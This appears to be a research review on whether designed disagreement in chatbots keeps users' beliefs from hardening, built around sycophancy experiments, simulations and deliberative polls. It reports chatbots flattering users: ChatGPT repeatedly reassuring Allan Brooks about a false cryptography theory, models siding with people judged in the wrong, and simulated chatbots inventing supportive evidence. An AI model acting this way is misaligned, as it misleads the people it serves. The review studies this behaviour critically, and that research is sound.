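# Does Built-In Disagreement in AI Chatbots Keep Users' Beliefs from Hardening?

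## What the question asks and how belief entrenchment is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude let people converse with a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate more text. Hundreds of millions of people use them every week, for recipes and office work but also to discuss their beliefs. Many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with or flatter users regardless of merit. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that when people who already lean the same way discuss an issue, they tend to end up with more extreme views in that direction. This is called group polarisation, and an agreeable chatbot might have a similar effect on one person. One possible remedy is built-in disagreement, meaning any feature designed to bring opposing arguments or perspectives into the conversation. Whether it works depends partly on what counts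 as a hardened belief.

Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, had an agreeable conversation of this kind in May 2025. According to Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, Brooks asked ChatGPT about the number pi and remarked that mathematics seemed to him "a 2D approach to a 4D world". ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful. Brooks then suggested that numbers themselves might change over time and take on new properties, and ChatGPT replied that he had "pierced the veil". They had exchanged only 36 messages since he first asked about pi. Nine days after that first question, he was writing to security agencies to warn them, wrongly, that his theory had broken modern cryptography.

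Brooks had doubts throughout, but ChatGPT reassured him each of the more than 50 times he asked it for a reality check, according to the New York Times account in DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. He also asked Google's Gemini a leading question, and it answered that if the theory were viable he would be a modern-day Einstein. A week later, in a new chat, he described the theory neutrally, as a hypothetical, and Gemini said the chance that it was real was close to zero. When the reporters gave Gemini and Claude parts of the original ChatGPT conversation to continue, both kept encouraging him. So whether a chatbot disagreed with Brooks depended on how he asked and on what the conversation already contained.

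Extreme cases like his cannot show how often agreement hardens a belief. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm and found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. But they chose the logs because of the harm and had no logs from unharmed users for comparison.

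### What counts as entrenchment

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a conversation between a user and a chatbot as a loop. A user who is unsure about vaccines says that she has doubts about the flu shot. The chatbot can show her one of two news items: a study that finds no link between vaccines and autism, or a report of a child's severe allergic reaction. An impartial chatbot would pick one at random, but a sycophantic one picks the allergic reaction because it fits what she just said. She treats it as ordinary news, becomes a little more doubtful, and is then more likely to voice doubt in her next message, which influences the chatbot's next choice. This can happen even if every item is true. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes the underlying mistake as double-counting, since the user mistakes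 her own opinion, repeated back to her, for independent evidence.

Belief entrenchment occurs when a belief becomes more extreme, more certain or harder to revise without new evidence that warrants the change. The evidence condition is easy to forget. It is also hard to test, because someone who became more confident by learning from a good argument can give the same questionnaire answers as someone who was only flattered.

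One way round this is to look for a pattern across many changes of mind. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, start from a property of ideal reasoners: the direction of their next change should not be predictable from what they believe now. If *b* is the present belief, as a probability, and Δ*b* the coming change, then

E[Δ*b* | *b* = *p*] = 0 for every *p*.

Anyone who could foresee becoming more confident tomorrow ought to be more confident already. He and colleagues therefore regress the change in belief on the starting belief. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, whatever the evidence, and they call this pattern entrenchment. They applied the test to the written reasoning of language models. Applying it to people would need care because survey answers vary from day to day. Someone who ticks 95 one day will often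 tick something lower the next, which lowers the slope and can hide real entrenchment.

Experiments on people mostly use simpler measures. Attitude extremity is how far a stated position lies from the midpoint of the scale, so on a 0 to 100 scale of support for gun control, answers of 20 and 80 are equally extreme. Attitude certainty is how sure a person is of that position, and someone can be entirely sure that the right answer is 50. Steve Rathje and colleagues measured both in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. According to Iyer's (2025) summary in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, a sycophantic chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04.

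Willingness to revise a belief is harder to measure because researchers have to give people new evidence after the conversation and record how much their beliefs change. A study that ends at the last questionnaire omits this step.

Accuracy needs a question with a right answer. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had 557 people try to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was only that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds participants saw a sequence, stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. For some, the chatbot supplied new sequences that fitted the guess; for others it supplied sequences that broke it. Confidence rose by 9.5 points on average in the confirming condition and fell by 20.6 in the disconfirming one. Yet only 14.1% of the people who saw their guesses broken found the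 rule, against 8.4% of those who saw them confirmed, and a gap of that size could be chance. (It could also be a real benefit, since the data are compatible with an advantage of up to about 14 percentage points.)

Participants who saw disconfirming sequences became better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Among those who never found the rule, confidence fell by 15.8 points with disconfirming sequences and rose by 10.5 points with confirming ones. The drop in confidence is an improvement, although these participants still had the wrong answer.

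### Change from what?

Suppose a woman believes that wind supplies 60% of her country's electricity and rates her certainty at 90 out of 100. The true figure is 30%. After talking to a chatbot that disagrees with her, she lowers her certainty to 70 but still answers 60%, so her estimate is no more accurate than before.

It does not follow that the chatbot took away those 20 points. Imagine three groups of people who all start, on average, where she did:

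| Group (invented figures) | Certainty before | Certainty after | Change | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation (control) | 90 | 78 | −12 | |
| Chatbot that disagrees | 90 | 70 | −20 | −8 |
| Chatbot that agrees | 90 | 90 | 0 | +12 |

The people who talked to nobody still lost 12 points of certainty, perhaps because a second look at the question made them notice how little they knew. Disagreement therefore accounts for 8 of the 20 points lost by people who talked to the disagreeing chatbot. The agreeable chatbot kept people 12 points more certain than they would otherwise have been, which a before-and-after comparison misses without the control group.

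A study's conclusion can also depend on its control group. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants decisions from a set of 30, on subjects such as investing and sharing money, and recorded which way each person leaned. They then randomly assigned people to no chat, an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. Comparing only the two chatbots would suggest that sycophancy pushes people apart, because those who leaned opposite ways ended further apart with the more sycophantic one. But compared with no chat, neither chatbot pushed them apart, and the ordinary one brought their choices closer by 0.22 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot also raised confidence, but on tasks with a correct answer it raised accuracy too, by 0.12 standard deviations, so the added confidence is not by itself evidence of entrenchment.

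### Forms of built-in disagreement

The bluntest form of built-in disagreement is a chatbot that opposes the user. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gives a working version, a "challenging AI" that questions the user's views and offers counterarguments. Such a chatbot need not be rude, although *Antagonistic AI* (2024) sketches a range of systems that are, including dismissive and interrupting ones. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) splits sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, so a chatbot could stop agreeing uncritically but still compliment the user.

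A chatbot can instead present both sides and take neither. This tries the user's patience less, but it doesn't suit some beliefs. Brooks did not need a balanced account of his theory, because there was no case for it.

Several personas can also share the screen and answer or debate one another. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) mock up this design in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, with a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher. No persona sums up the discussion at the end, so the user has to.

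In the remaining form, a prompt makes the user argue the other side herself from the start. Psychologists call this instruction "consider the opposite". The user works out how her belief could be wrong, or how she would judge the evidence if it pointed the other way. Socratic chatbots, which ask probing questions and hold back answers, are similar to this approach. Ghosh and colleagues also describe a hybrid in which the user must commit to a position before the chatbot shows any counterarguments.

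In all of these, the chatbot disagrees because it has been told to. Research on groups distinguishes between sincere dissent, where someone holds the opposing view, and assigned dissent, where someone is told to argue it, as a devil's advocate is. A chatbot in devil's advocate mode counts as assigned dissent, at least if the user knows about the mode.

### Four views of what disagreement does

Four bodies of research lead to different expectations about whether built-in disagreement would help. Work on group deliberation supports the view that hearing the other side prevents polarisation, because beliefs harden when the arguments that participants bring between them, known as the argument pool, are lopsided. Debiasing researchers are less hopeful about mere exposure and hold that people must think through the opposite case themselves. Researchers who study minority dissent argue that assigned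 disagreement is weaker than sincere dissent, since listeners discount an objection that someone was told to make. Persuasion research supports the view that changing beliefs takes evidence, not just disagreement. *Just the Facts* (2026) concludes that AI dialogues reduce conspiracy beliefs mainly by supplying relevant, well-reasoned counterevidence.

Suppose a chatbot gives a user three sound objections to her opinion on rent control. If exposure to objections is enough, reading them will keep her belief from hardening. If people have to do the thinking themselves, reading them will change little, and she would have done better to write them herself. If sincerity matters, the same objections should move her more when they come from someone who actually opposes her view. If evidence is what counts, all that matters is whether the objections contain facts that she lacked and that bear on her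 reasons. These views can be partly true together. They differ on who has to produce the counterargument, whether its source matters, and whether opposition has any effect beyond the information it contains.

A fuller argument pool should make people less extreme, whether or not their extreme position was wrong. But good evidence should make them more accurate, which will sometimes mean more extreme.

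### From a group to one person and a machine

Much of the older research studied people talking face to face, and not all of it applies to chatbots. Psychologists mainly explain group polarisation in two ways. Members hear new arguments for the side they already favour, and they compare themselves with one another and take more extreme positions to win approval. The first explanation applies fairly directly to chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. But a one-sided set of arguments can still include points the user had missed, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest this is why their chatbot brought users' views closer together despite its bias.

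The part about approval seems to apply less to a person alone with a chatbot, who has no peers to impress, but somewhat surprisingly it applies again when there are several chatbots. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss social issues with one, three or five AI agents, keeping the arguments the same throughout. Participants felt more pressure to conform with groups of agents than with a single agent, and their opinions shifted more. When the agents agreed with a participant, groups also left that participant more polarised. Going from three agents to five did not increase these effects, and more people began to reject the agents' arguments. The result is both encouraging and a warning for multi-persona designs, because four voices from one model may feel like a crowd but are not four independent sources.

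People may also assume that a chatbot has no stake in the argument. Across four studies with 2,061 participants, *How AI Sources Can Increase Openness to Opposing Views* found that people saw AI sources of opposing messages as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them. But Rathje's experiments compared chatbots with each other rather than with humans, and participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Perceived political bias also makes LLMs less persuasive, according to the title of *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026). The source may matter less than these findings imply, however, because PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that such conversations worked whether or not people recognised the AI as an AI.

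The largest difference between a jury and a chatbot may be that chatbot users can control whether they hear disagreement. A juror cannot dismiss another juror who disagrees, but a chatbot user can close the window, rephrase the question until they get an answer they like, or instruct the chatbot to stop objecting. Even the mock-up by Ghosh and colleagues lets users adjust how many personas they see and how much those personas differ. An experiment that keeps people in a conversation with a chatbot that disagrees with them measures how disagreement affects those who hear it, but not how many people would choose to hear it.

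## Whether one-to-one chatbot conversations entrench beliefs

Built-in disagreement would have little to prevent if ordinary chatbot conversations didn't harden beliefs. Theory suggests they may, because someone can reason correctly from every reply and still end up almost certain of something false. Experiments on people show a smaller and less consistent effect, and in one large study an ordinary chatbot made people's choices more moderate.

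### How repeated agreement produces certainty

In a hypothetical example, a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that a supplement has improved her memory. She assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree that it has if the supplement works as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, each agreement doubles her odds. Five agreements raise them from 1:1 to 32:1, a probability of about 97%.

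But suppose the chatbot would have agreed with her regardless. Its agreement was then just as likely if the supplement did nothing, so she should have multiplied her odds by 1 each time and stayed at 50%. Her arithmetic was right, but she was wrong about what the chatbot's agreement was worth. (Even with a reliable chatbot she would have gone too far if all five replies repeated the same reason, since only the first would have been new evidence.)

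Batista and Griffiths give a more general argument, in which the chatbot supplies examples instead of agreement. The user starts with some data, *d*₀, and gives each possible explanation *h* a probability, *p*(*h* | *d*₀). She picks one explanation at random, in proportion to those probabilities, and tells the chatbot that it is her guess. An unbiased chatbot ignores the guess and draws its next example from the world. She raises the probability of the explanations that predicted the example well and lowers the others. After many rounds, the explanation that best fits the world has the highest probability.

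A sycophantic chatbot draws its example, *d*₁, from those she would expect to see if her guess were true. She does not know this and updates in the usual way. Averaged over the guesses she might have made and the examples she might then have seen, her new belief equals her old one:

E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

The chatbot generates its examples from the user's own expectations, regardless of what is true, so on average she cannot learn anything from them.

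Individual users' beliefs still change, though. Suppose 100 people each give a 70% probability to the rule "numbers that go up by two" and 30% to "even numbers". About 70 of them name the first rule, see many examples of it and become sure of it. The other 30 or so become just as sure of the second. The average belief in the first rule is still about 70%, but everyone is now certain, and if the real rule is "even numbers", about 70 people are certain of the wrong rule.

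The test that He and colleagues proposed would not detect this problem, because it detects only changes in belief that are predictable from the starting belief, and here the average change is zero. It would detect the problem only if users tended to name the explanation they thought most likely, because strong beliefs would then predictably grow stronger.

### What the model of delusional spirals assumes

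The United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical proof that an agreeable chatbot can drive even a perfectly rational person to delusion. It is referring to the paper by Chandra and colleagues with the vaccine example, which reports computer simulations of an idealised user and has no data on people.

The simulated user starts out considering a true statement and a false one equally likely. In each round she voices one of them, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each of which points towards the truth 60% of the time. With probability π, which Chandra and colleagues vary, it gives whichever reply best supports what she just said, making up evidence if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of its two pieces of evidence at random and reports it honestly. She assumes every reply is an honest report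 of randomly chosen evidence. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each value of π and counted how often the user passed 99% confidence in the false statement.

This almost never happened when the chatbot was impartial. It happened significantly more often even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, rising to half of the conversations when every reply was. In the other half, the user became sure of the truth, because the chatbot backed whichever opinion she voiced first. The most sycophantic chatbot therefore misled only half of its users, and users who started out leaning towards the truth fell into false certainty less often. Both parts of UNU's claim that the spiral is "structurally guaranteed, regardless of the user's initial skepticism" are therefore wrong.

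Chandra and colleagues also tried two remedies. Limiting the chatbot to true evidence made false certainty rarer but did not eliminate it, since the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. The rate fell much further when users knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and could estimate how sycophantic it was. They then recognized heavily sycophantic chatbots and stopped learning from them. But a chatbot that selected true evidence misled these wary users more often than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to notice.

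A chatbot that made up evidence at random, without regard to the user's opinion, misled fewer unsuspecting users than the sycophantic one at every π above zero. Much of the harm therefore came from tailoring replies to what the user said, and a remedy could stop the tailoring without making the chatbot disagree with her.

### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument with the 2-4-6 guessing game, run by GPT-5.1. Some chatbots gave sequences that fitted the player's guess, and others gave sequences that broke it. A default version had no instructions about which sequences to choose, and another used a list of random even numbers, whatever the player had guessed.

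| How the chatbot chose sequences | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot's own choice | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Players with the default chatbot found the rule least often and still became slightly more confident, although nobody had told the chatbot to please them. Players given random sequences were five times as likely to find it. In another version, the chatbot praised players enthusiastically but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of its players found the rule. So the examples probably did more harm than the praise.

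Batista and Griffiths call the default chatbot and the one that fitted its sequences to the guess statistically equivalent, but they define this loosely. For rule discovery, they allowed a gap of up to 11.9 percentage points, which is larger than either group's discovery rate. The evidence that random sequences helped is much stronger. Dropout could explain some of their advantage, since 16.1% of players in that group never gave a final confidence rating, against 1.8% of those whose sequences fitted their guesses. But even if all the dropouts in the random-sequence group had failed, about a quarter of the group would still have found the rule.

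A bigger worry is that the game suits the theory unusually well. Most players guess something narrower than the true rule, such as "even numbers going up by two", so every sequence that fits their guess also fits the true rule, and they can't discover their mistake by testing such sequences. Outside the game, looking for confirming cases is often sensible, for instance when what people are looking for is rare. Players also have no stake in a number rule and no prior knowledge of it, and it is unclear whether confidence in deeply held political beliefs would be easier or harder to inflate.

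The most useful result for designers of built-in disagreement may be that random sequences did better than sequences chosen to contradict the user's guess. Evidence chosen only because it contradicts a user still depends on what the user said. For example, someone who guesses "going up by two" might get 2-8-14 from the chatbot that contradicts guesses, which rules out her guess but not "going up in equal steps", which is also wrong. A random sequence such as 40-6-22 would rule out both.

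### Conviction in personal quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied a belief in which people do have a stake: who was in the right in a quarrel. They began by comparing 11 language models with human advisers, using requests for advice, accounts of conflicts and descriptions of harmful or dishonest acts. On average the models affirmed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. (Cheng and colleagues picked the posts for that verdict, so the human figure was zero by design.)

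They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined themselves as the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done.

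People felt more in the right when the reply took their side, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale for the imagined disputes and 1.04 for the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points respectively. Both effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because participants could weigh the chatbot's opinion against their own memories. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an affirming one.

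Neither a warm tone nor a label saying a human wrote the reply significantly changed these effects. The content of the replies may matter more. Affirming replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, so participants who read them saw a more one-sided set of considerations.

The one-point difference for real conflicts is between people whose chatbot approved of their conduct and people whose chatbot disapproved. The experiments had no group that talked to nobody, and Cheng and colleagues included no neutral chatbot because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The difference therefore doesn't show how much an affirming chatbot hardens people's convictions. Most of it may come from the disapproving chatbot softening people who would otherwise have stayed as sure as they were. In that case the experiment would support built-in disagreement but be weak evidence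 that ordinary conversations entrench beliefs. Still, the affirming chatbot in the live conversations endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial products do, so people who consult those products about a quarrel probably come away surer of themselves than they would after talking to a disapproving chatbot.

### Evidence that chatbots moderate opinion

Conlon and Schwardmann, unlike Cheng and colleagues, included a group that made the same decisions without any chat. In their study, the ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned opposite ways closer together. This happened even though participants began with a ready-made message, which they could edit, saying which way they were leaning, which made it easy for the chatbot to pander. The gap between the two sides narrowed to at least a marginally significant degree in 10 of the 30 tasks, and the only comparable sign of widening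 came when people put a price on two bags of coffee.

Few researchers expected this. When Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 of them, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart. Some who predicted moderation thought that flattery would backfire and make people reconsider. The data do not support that explanation, because choices moderated less when the chatbot gave more one-sided support. Extra thinking time does not seem to be the reason either, since the effect was no larger in tasks that people thought about for longer.

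Confidence rose nearly as much on tasks without a correct answer (0.12 standard deviations) as on tasks with one (0.14), but the researchers could check the rise against accuracy only on tasks with a correct answer. Someone can therefore leave a conversation with a less extreme position but more confidence in it. Whether that counts as entrenchment depends on whether anything they heard justified the added confidence.

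The finding may not extend to settled beliefs. Participants divided money with a stranger, priced a lottery ticket or forecast a company's earnings, and few people start with a settled view on any of these. The most political task concerned a hypothetical policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 and cause 10% inflation. Conlon and Schwardmann note that on four polarised political issues, Rathje's experiments found no effect of standard chatbots on attitudes in either direction.

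*DeliberationBench* (2026) covers more political topics, with 4,088 conversations on 65 policy questions. The researchers compared the resulting changes of opinion with those from earlier deliberative polls, in which a cross-section of citizens vote on an issue, read balanced briefings and discuss it, then vote again. The chatbots tended to move opinion on the same questions as the polls had, and in the same direction. This also held within each political party and among people with different starting attitudes. A chatbot that only echoed its users would have pushed supporters and opponents of a policy in opposite directions, so the pattern looks more like learning than flattery. But a similar average shift does not guarantee that the two sides ended up closer together.

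### Chatbots, search engines and contested topics

*Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with search engines, which people might otherwise have used. Each of its 194 participants used one or the other to research one of four old debates (bottled water, social media, vegetarianism or school uniforms) and reported their attitude before and after. About two thirds of each group did not change their attitude at all. Attitudes grew stronger for 16.3% of chatbot users and 17.7% of search users, and weaker for 12.2% and 11.5% respectively. Another 5.1% of chatbot users and 3.1% of search users switched sides. Both groups were almost equally certain at the end, at 4.37 out of 5 for chatbot users and 4.36 for search users.

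These results are weak evidence against the idea that chatbots entrench beliefs much more than search engines do. With fewer than 100 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The researchers measured certainty only afterwards, and they treated attitudes as a side question in a study of learning. They also told people to research the topic, not to argue for their own opinion, so the chatbot may often have had no opinion to agree with. Similar results for the two tools could also mean that both entrench beliefs a little, since search engines also return one-sided results for one-sided queries.

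In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 participants discussed their own opinions on social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with versions of GPT-5.4-mini. In 28.3% of discussions with the ordinary version, the participant's opinion ended up further from the neutral midpoint than before. That is more than in *Search or Chat?*, although the two studies used different questions and measured strengthening differently.

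Participants' confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale across all versions of the chatbot, including one instructed to put accuracy before agreement. The average rise did not differ significantly between versions, although participants were more likely to become less confident with the accuracy-first version than with the ordinary one (13.9% of discussions versus 3.6%). Agreement is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. People may grow more confident just by putting their reasons into words or by answering the same question a second time, and separating these effects from the effect of the conversation would have required a group without a chatbot.

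There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that political polarisation among Reddit users intensified after ChatGPT's release, while hostility declined. The study covers only early effects, and early ChatGPT users may have been unusual. It also measures public posts, which may differ from what people came to believe in private conversations.

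### How much there is to prevent

The experiments conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they set their chatbots against different alternatives.

| Study | Topics | Chatbot | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | A number rule | GPT-5.1 | Versions that chose different examples |
| Cheng and colleagues, live conversations | Participants' own quarrels | One that affirmed users about as often as commercial products | One that disapproved |
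| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 decisions, many of them about money | GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 | No conversation |
| Yu and colleagues | Four long-running debates | GPT-5 mini | A search engine |
| Naveed and Fain | Three policy proposals | GPT-5.4-mini | Versions with more or less sycophantic instructions |

Only Conlon and Schwardmann can compare having a conversation with having none, and they found that conversations made people's choices more moderate. This result probably isn't specific to the two models they used, because they sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found similar sycophancy on average, with no clear upward trend over time. Short conversations with ordinary chatbots therefore seem to add little extremity for built-in disagreement to prevent. They more often add confidence, and in the number game participants became more confident without getting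 any closer to the right answer. The problem may be worse in personal quarrels, where the chatbot has only the user's account of what happened.

All of these conversations were short. They averaged about three minutes in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, three prompts in *Search or Chat?* and three or four exchanges in Naveed and Fain's study. Cheng and colleagues stopped theirs at eight turns. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, each supporting reply multiplies an unsuspecting user's odds by 1.5. Three in a row would raise her confidence from 50% to 77%, but to pass 99% she would need 12 more supporting replies than opposing ones. An eight-turn conversation would therefore be too short to produce such a spiral, even if the model were exactly right.

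The model seems too pessimistic about brief exchanges with ordinary chatbots. Real replies usually include some arguments against the user's view, and the user has often already taken the arguments for it into account. It is unclear whether these protections last through weeks of conversation, particularly if chatbots agree more as a conversation goes on. To find out, researchers would have to follow people like Allan Brooks from before they become convinced, alongside similar people who do not use a chatbot.

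## The view that hearing the other side prevents polarisation

Ordinary chatbots may harden beliefs less than the simulations predict because their replies usually contain some arguments against the user's view. If that is the reason, the natural remedy for entrenchment is to include more such arguments. Two scholars of democracy gave the best-known reasons to expect this to work, although people often cite them against each other.

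Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, is better known for warning that people who talk only with those who agree with them drift towards extremes, which he called the law of group polarisation. But he also expects groups made up of "equally opposed subgroups" to move towards the middle, provided that their members listen to one another and do not hold rigidly to their positions. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013) quote this passage in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*.

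James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, runs deliberative polls, which give participants balanced briefings and time for discussion. *DeliberationBench* used these polls as its yardstick. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) suggest that many partisans formed their opinions from one side's arguments and never heard the other side's, or never took them seriously. Hearing those arguments should bring the parties closer, at least among people who are trying to be accurate, and people try harder to be accurate when they expect to have to justify their views. Fishkin and colleagues don't expect every conversation across party lines to have this effect, because in everyday political talk partisans tend to look for flaws in unwelcome arguments and accept welcome ones uncritically, which could push the parties further apart.

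So both men expect opposing arguments to help, and both attach conditions. Most of the dispute over the evidence concerns the conditions.

### How like-minded talk moves people

According to the argument-pool explanation, a group can polarise just because its members tell each other what they know. Suppose there are six arguments for building a bypass, A to F, and six against. Ana knows A, B and C; Ben knows A, D and E; Cal knows B, D and F; and Dee knows C, E and F. All four know the same one argument against the bypass, so each starts with three arguments for and one against, and is mildly in favour.

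When supporters of the bypass share their arguments, each learns three new ones for it and none against. If four opponents then join and share the five missing arguments, everyone has heard all twelve.

| | Arguments for | Arguments against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person at the start | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| After the four pool what they know | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| After opponents add the missing five | 6 | 6 | 50% |

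Nobody in the example lied, flattered anyone or reasoned badly. Each person took account of three new arguments, and their mistake was to treat the pooled arguments as a fair sample of all the arguments. The example also shows that talk among like-minded people should not shift their views when they all know the same arguments already. If all four had known A, B and C and nothing else in favour, they would have left the conversation as they entered it, with three arguments for and one against.

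The example treats all twelve arguments as equally good. If the five missing arguments were weak, six to one would be close to the right answer, and hearing the opponents would have moved everyone away from it. A balanced pool corrects a biased sample of arguments, but it improves beliefs only where the arguments themselves are roughly balanced.

The other main explanation, social comparison, is that people shift their views to gain approval. Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) describe the process in *Samtal om svenskan*, a Swedish-language study of discussion groups in Finland. People want harmony with the group, so they adjust to what the others seem to think. Like-minded groups tend to admire strong statements of the shared opinion, so a member who wants more approval may take a position slightly beyond the average. If several members do this, the average moves, and someone who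 arrived clearly in favour now seems lukewarm.

The first mechanism can affect a person alone with a chatbot, because it requires only a source that knows arguments she does not. If Ana talks to a chatbot that knows all twelve arguments but offers only those that favour the bypass, she ends at six to one, as she would have after talking to her three friends. If the chatbot only repeats A, B and C in better prose, she stays at three to one.

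The arithmetic also shows how Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot could favour the user's side and still bring people's choices closer together. A source can do this if it leans less towards the user's side than the arguments she already knew. Suppose a chatbot with a similar slant gives Ana five arguments for the bypass and three against, including the three for and one against that she already knew. The share of her arguments that favour the bypass falls from 75% to about 63%.

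Social comparison explains polarisation less well when a user is alone with a chatbot, although a chatbot that praises each bolder claim more warmly could reward boldness much as an admiring group would. Praise also seemed to matter less than one-sided examples in Batista and Griffiths' number game. A one-sided pool of arguments is therefore the more likely cause in these conversations, which supports the view that opposing arguments would help.

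### Colorado and Dallas

Sunstein tested his warning with David Schkade and Reid Hastie in Colorado. They recruited 63 citizens from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. People met in small groups with others from their own city to discuss an international treaty on global warming, affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples. They recorded their views anonymously before and after. On all three issues, the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, while opinions within the groups became more alike.

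The final answers were anonymous, so the shift was probably not just a show of loyalty. The experiment is good evidence that people become more extreme in their views when they talk with like-minded people without a briefing, rules or a moderator. It is not evidence that an opponent would have prevented this, because no group included one. It also doesn't separate the effects of the two mechanisms, because members heard new arguments and learned each other's positions in the same conversation.

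Fishkin and his team did bring opponents together in person. For America in One Room, they brought a national sample of 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019, and 523 stayed to the end. The participants met in mixed groups of about 13 to discuss 47 policy proposals, which they rated from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) beforehand and again just before leaving. Another 844 people answered the same questions but had no briefings or discussions.

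Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. A proposal qualified if at least 15% of Democrats were at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans were at the other, and if most of those in each party who took a position were on the same side as their party's extremes. The average Democrat and the average Republican ended up closer together on 22 of the 26. They found the movement significant on 19, and on 20 when they compared it with the control group, whose opinions hardly changed.

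People who had started at 0 or 10 also moved towards each other on all 26 proposals. Some convergence was likely anyway, since someone at the end of a scale can move in only one direction. But these people moved significantly more than the corresponding people in the control group, so the weekend had some effect.

It is less clear that what it did was moderate people. Some of the averages look like this:

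| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |

The two parties did not both move toward the middle on any of these proposals. Republicans crossed the midpoint on cutting refugee admissions, while Democrats, who already opposed the cuts, opposed them more strongly. Both parties turned against the savings bond and became more favourable to the trade agreement. On eight of the 26 proposals, one party's average moved significantly further from the midpoint. Judged only by attitude extremity, those partisans hardened, but the gap between the parties narrowed on seven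 of the eight.

When opposing camps move in the same direction, they seem to be responding to reasons more than pulling each other closer. For instance, Democrats who became less supportive of expensive proposals talked about the national debt, and participants objected that a $15 minimum wage ignored local differences. But the shared shift might also reflect a slant in the briefings or the experts' answers, although Fishkin and colleagues tried to balance both.

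The larger difficulty is that participants got much more than disagreement. They had briefing papers and videos that people with opposing views had vetted, moderators trained to hide their own opinions, panels of competing experts, and neutral fact checkers who answered questions. Groups took no votes, and participants recorded their final opinions only in a confidential questionnaire. Fishkin and colleagues chose these features to counter both mechanisms. The briefings, moderators and panels widen the argument pool, and the secrecy removes the reward for going along with the crowd. The design is sensible for a civic event, but it is poorly suited to finding out which part works because participants got all the parts together.

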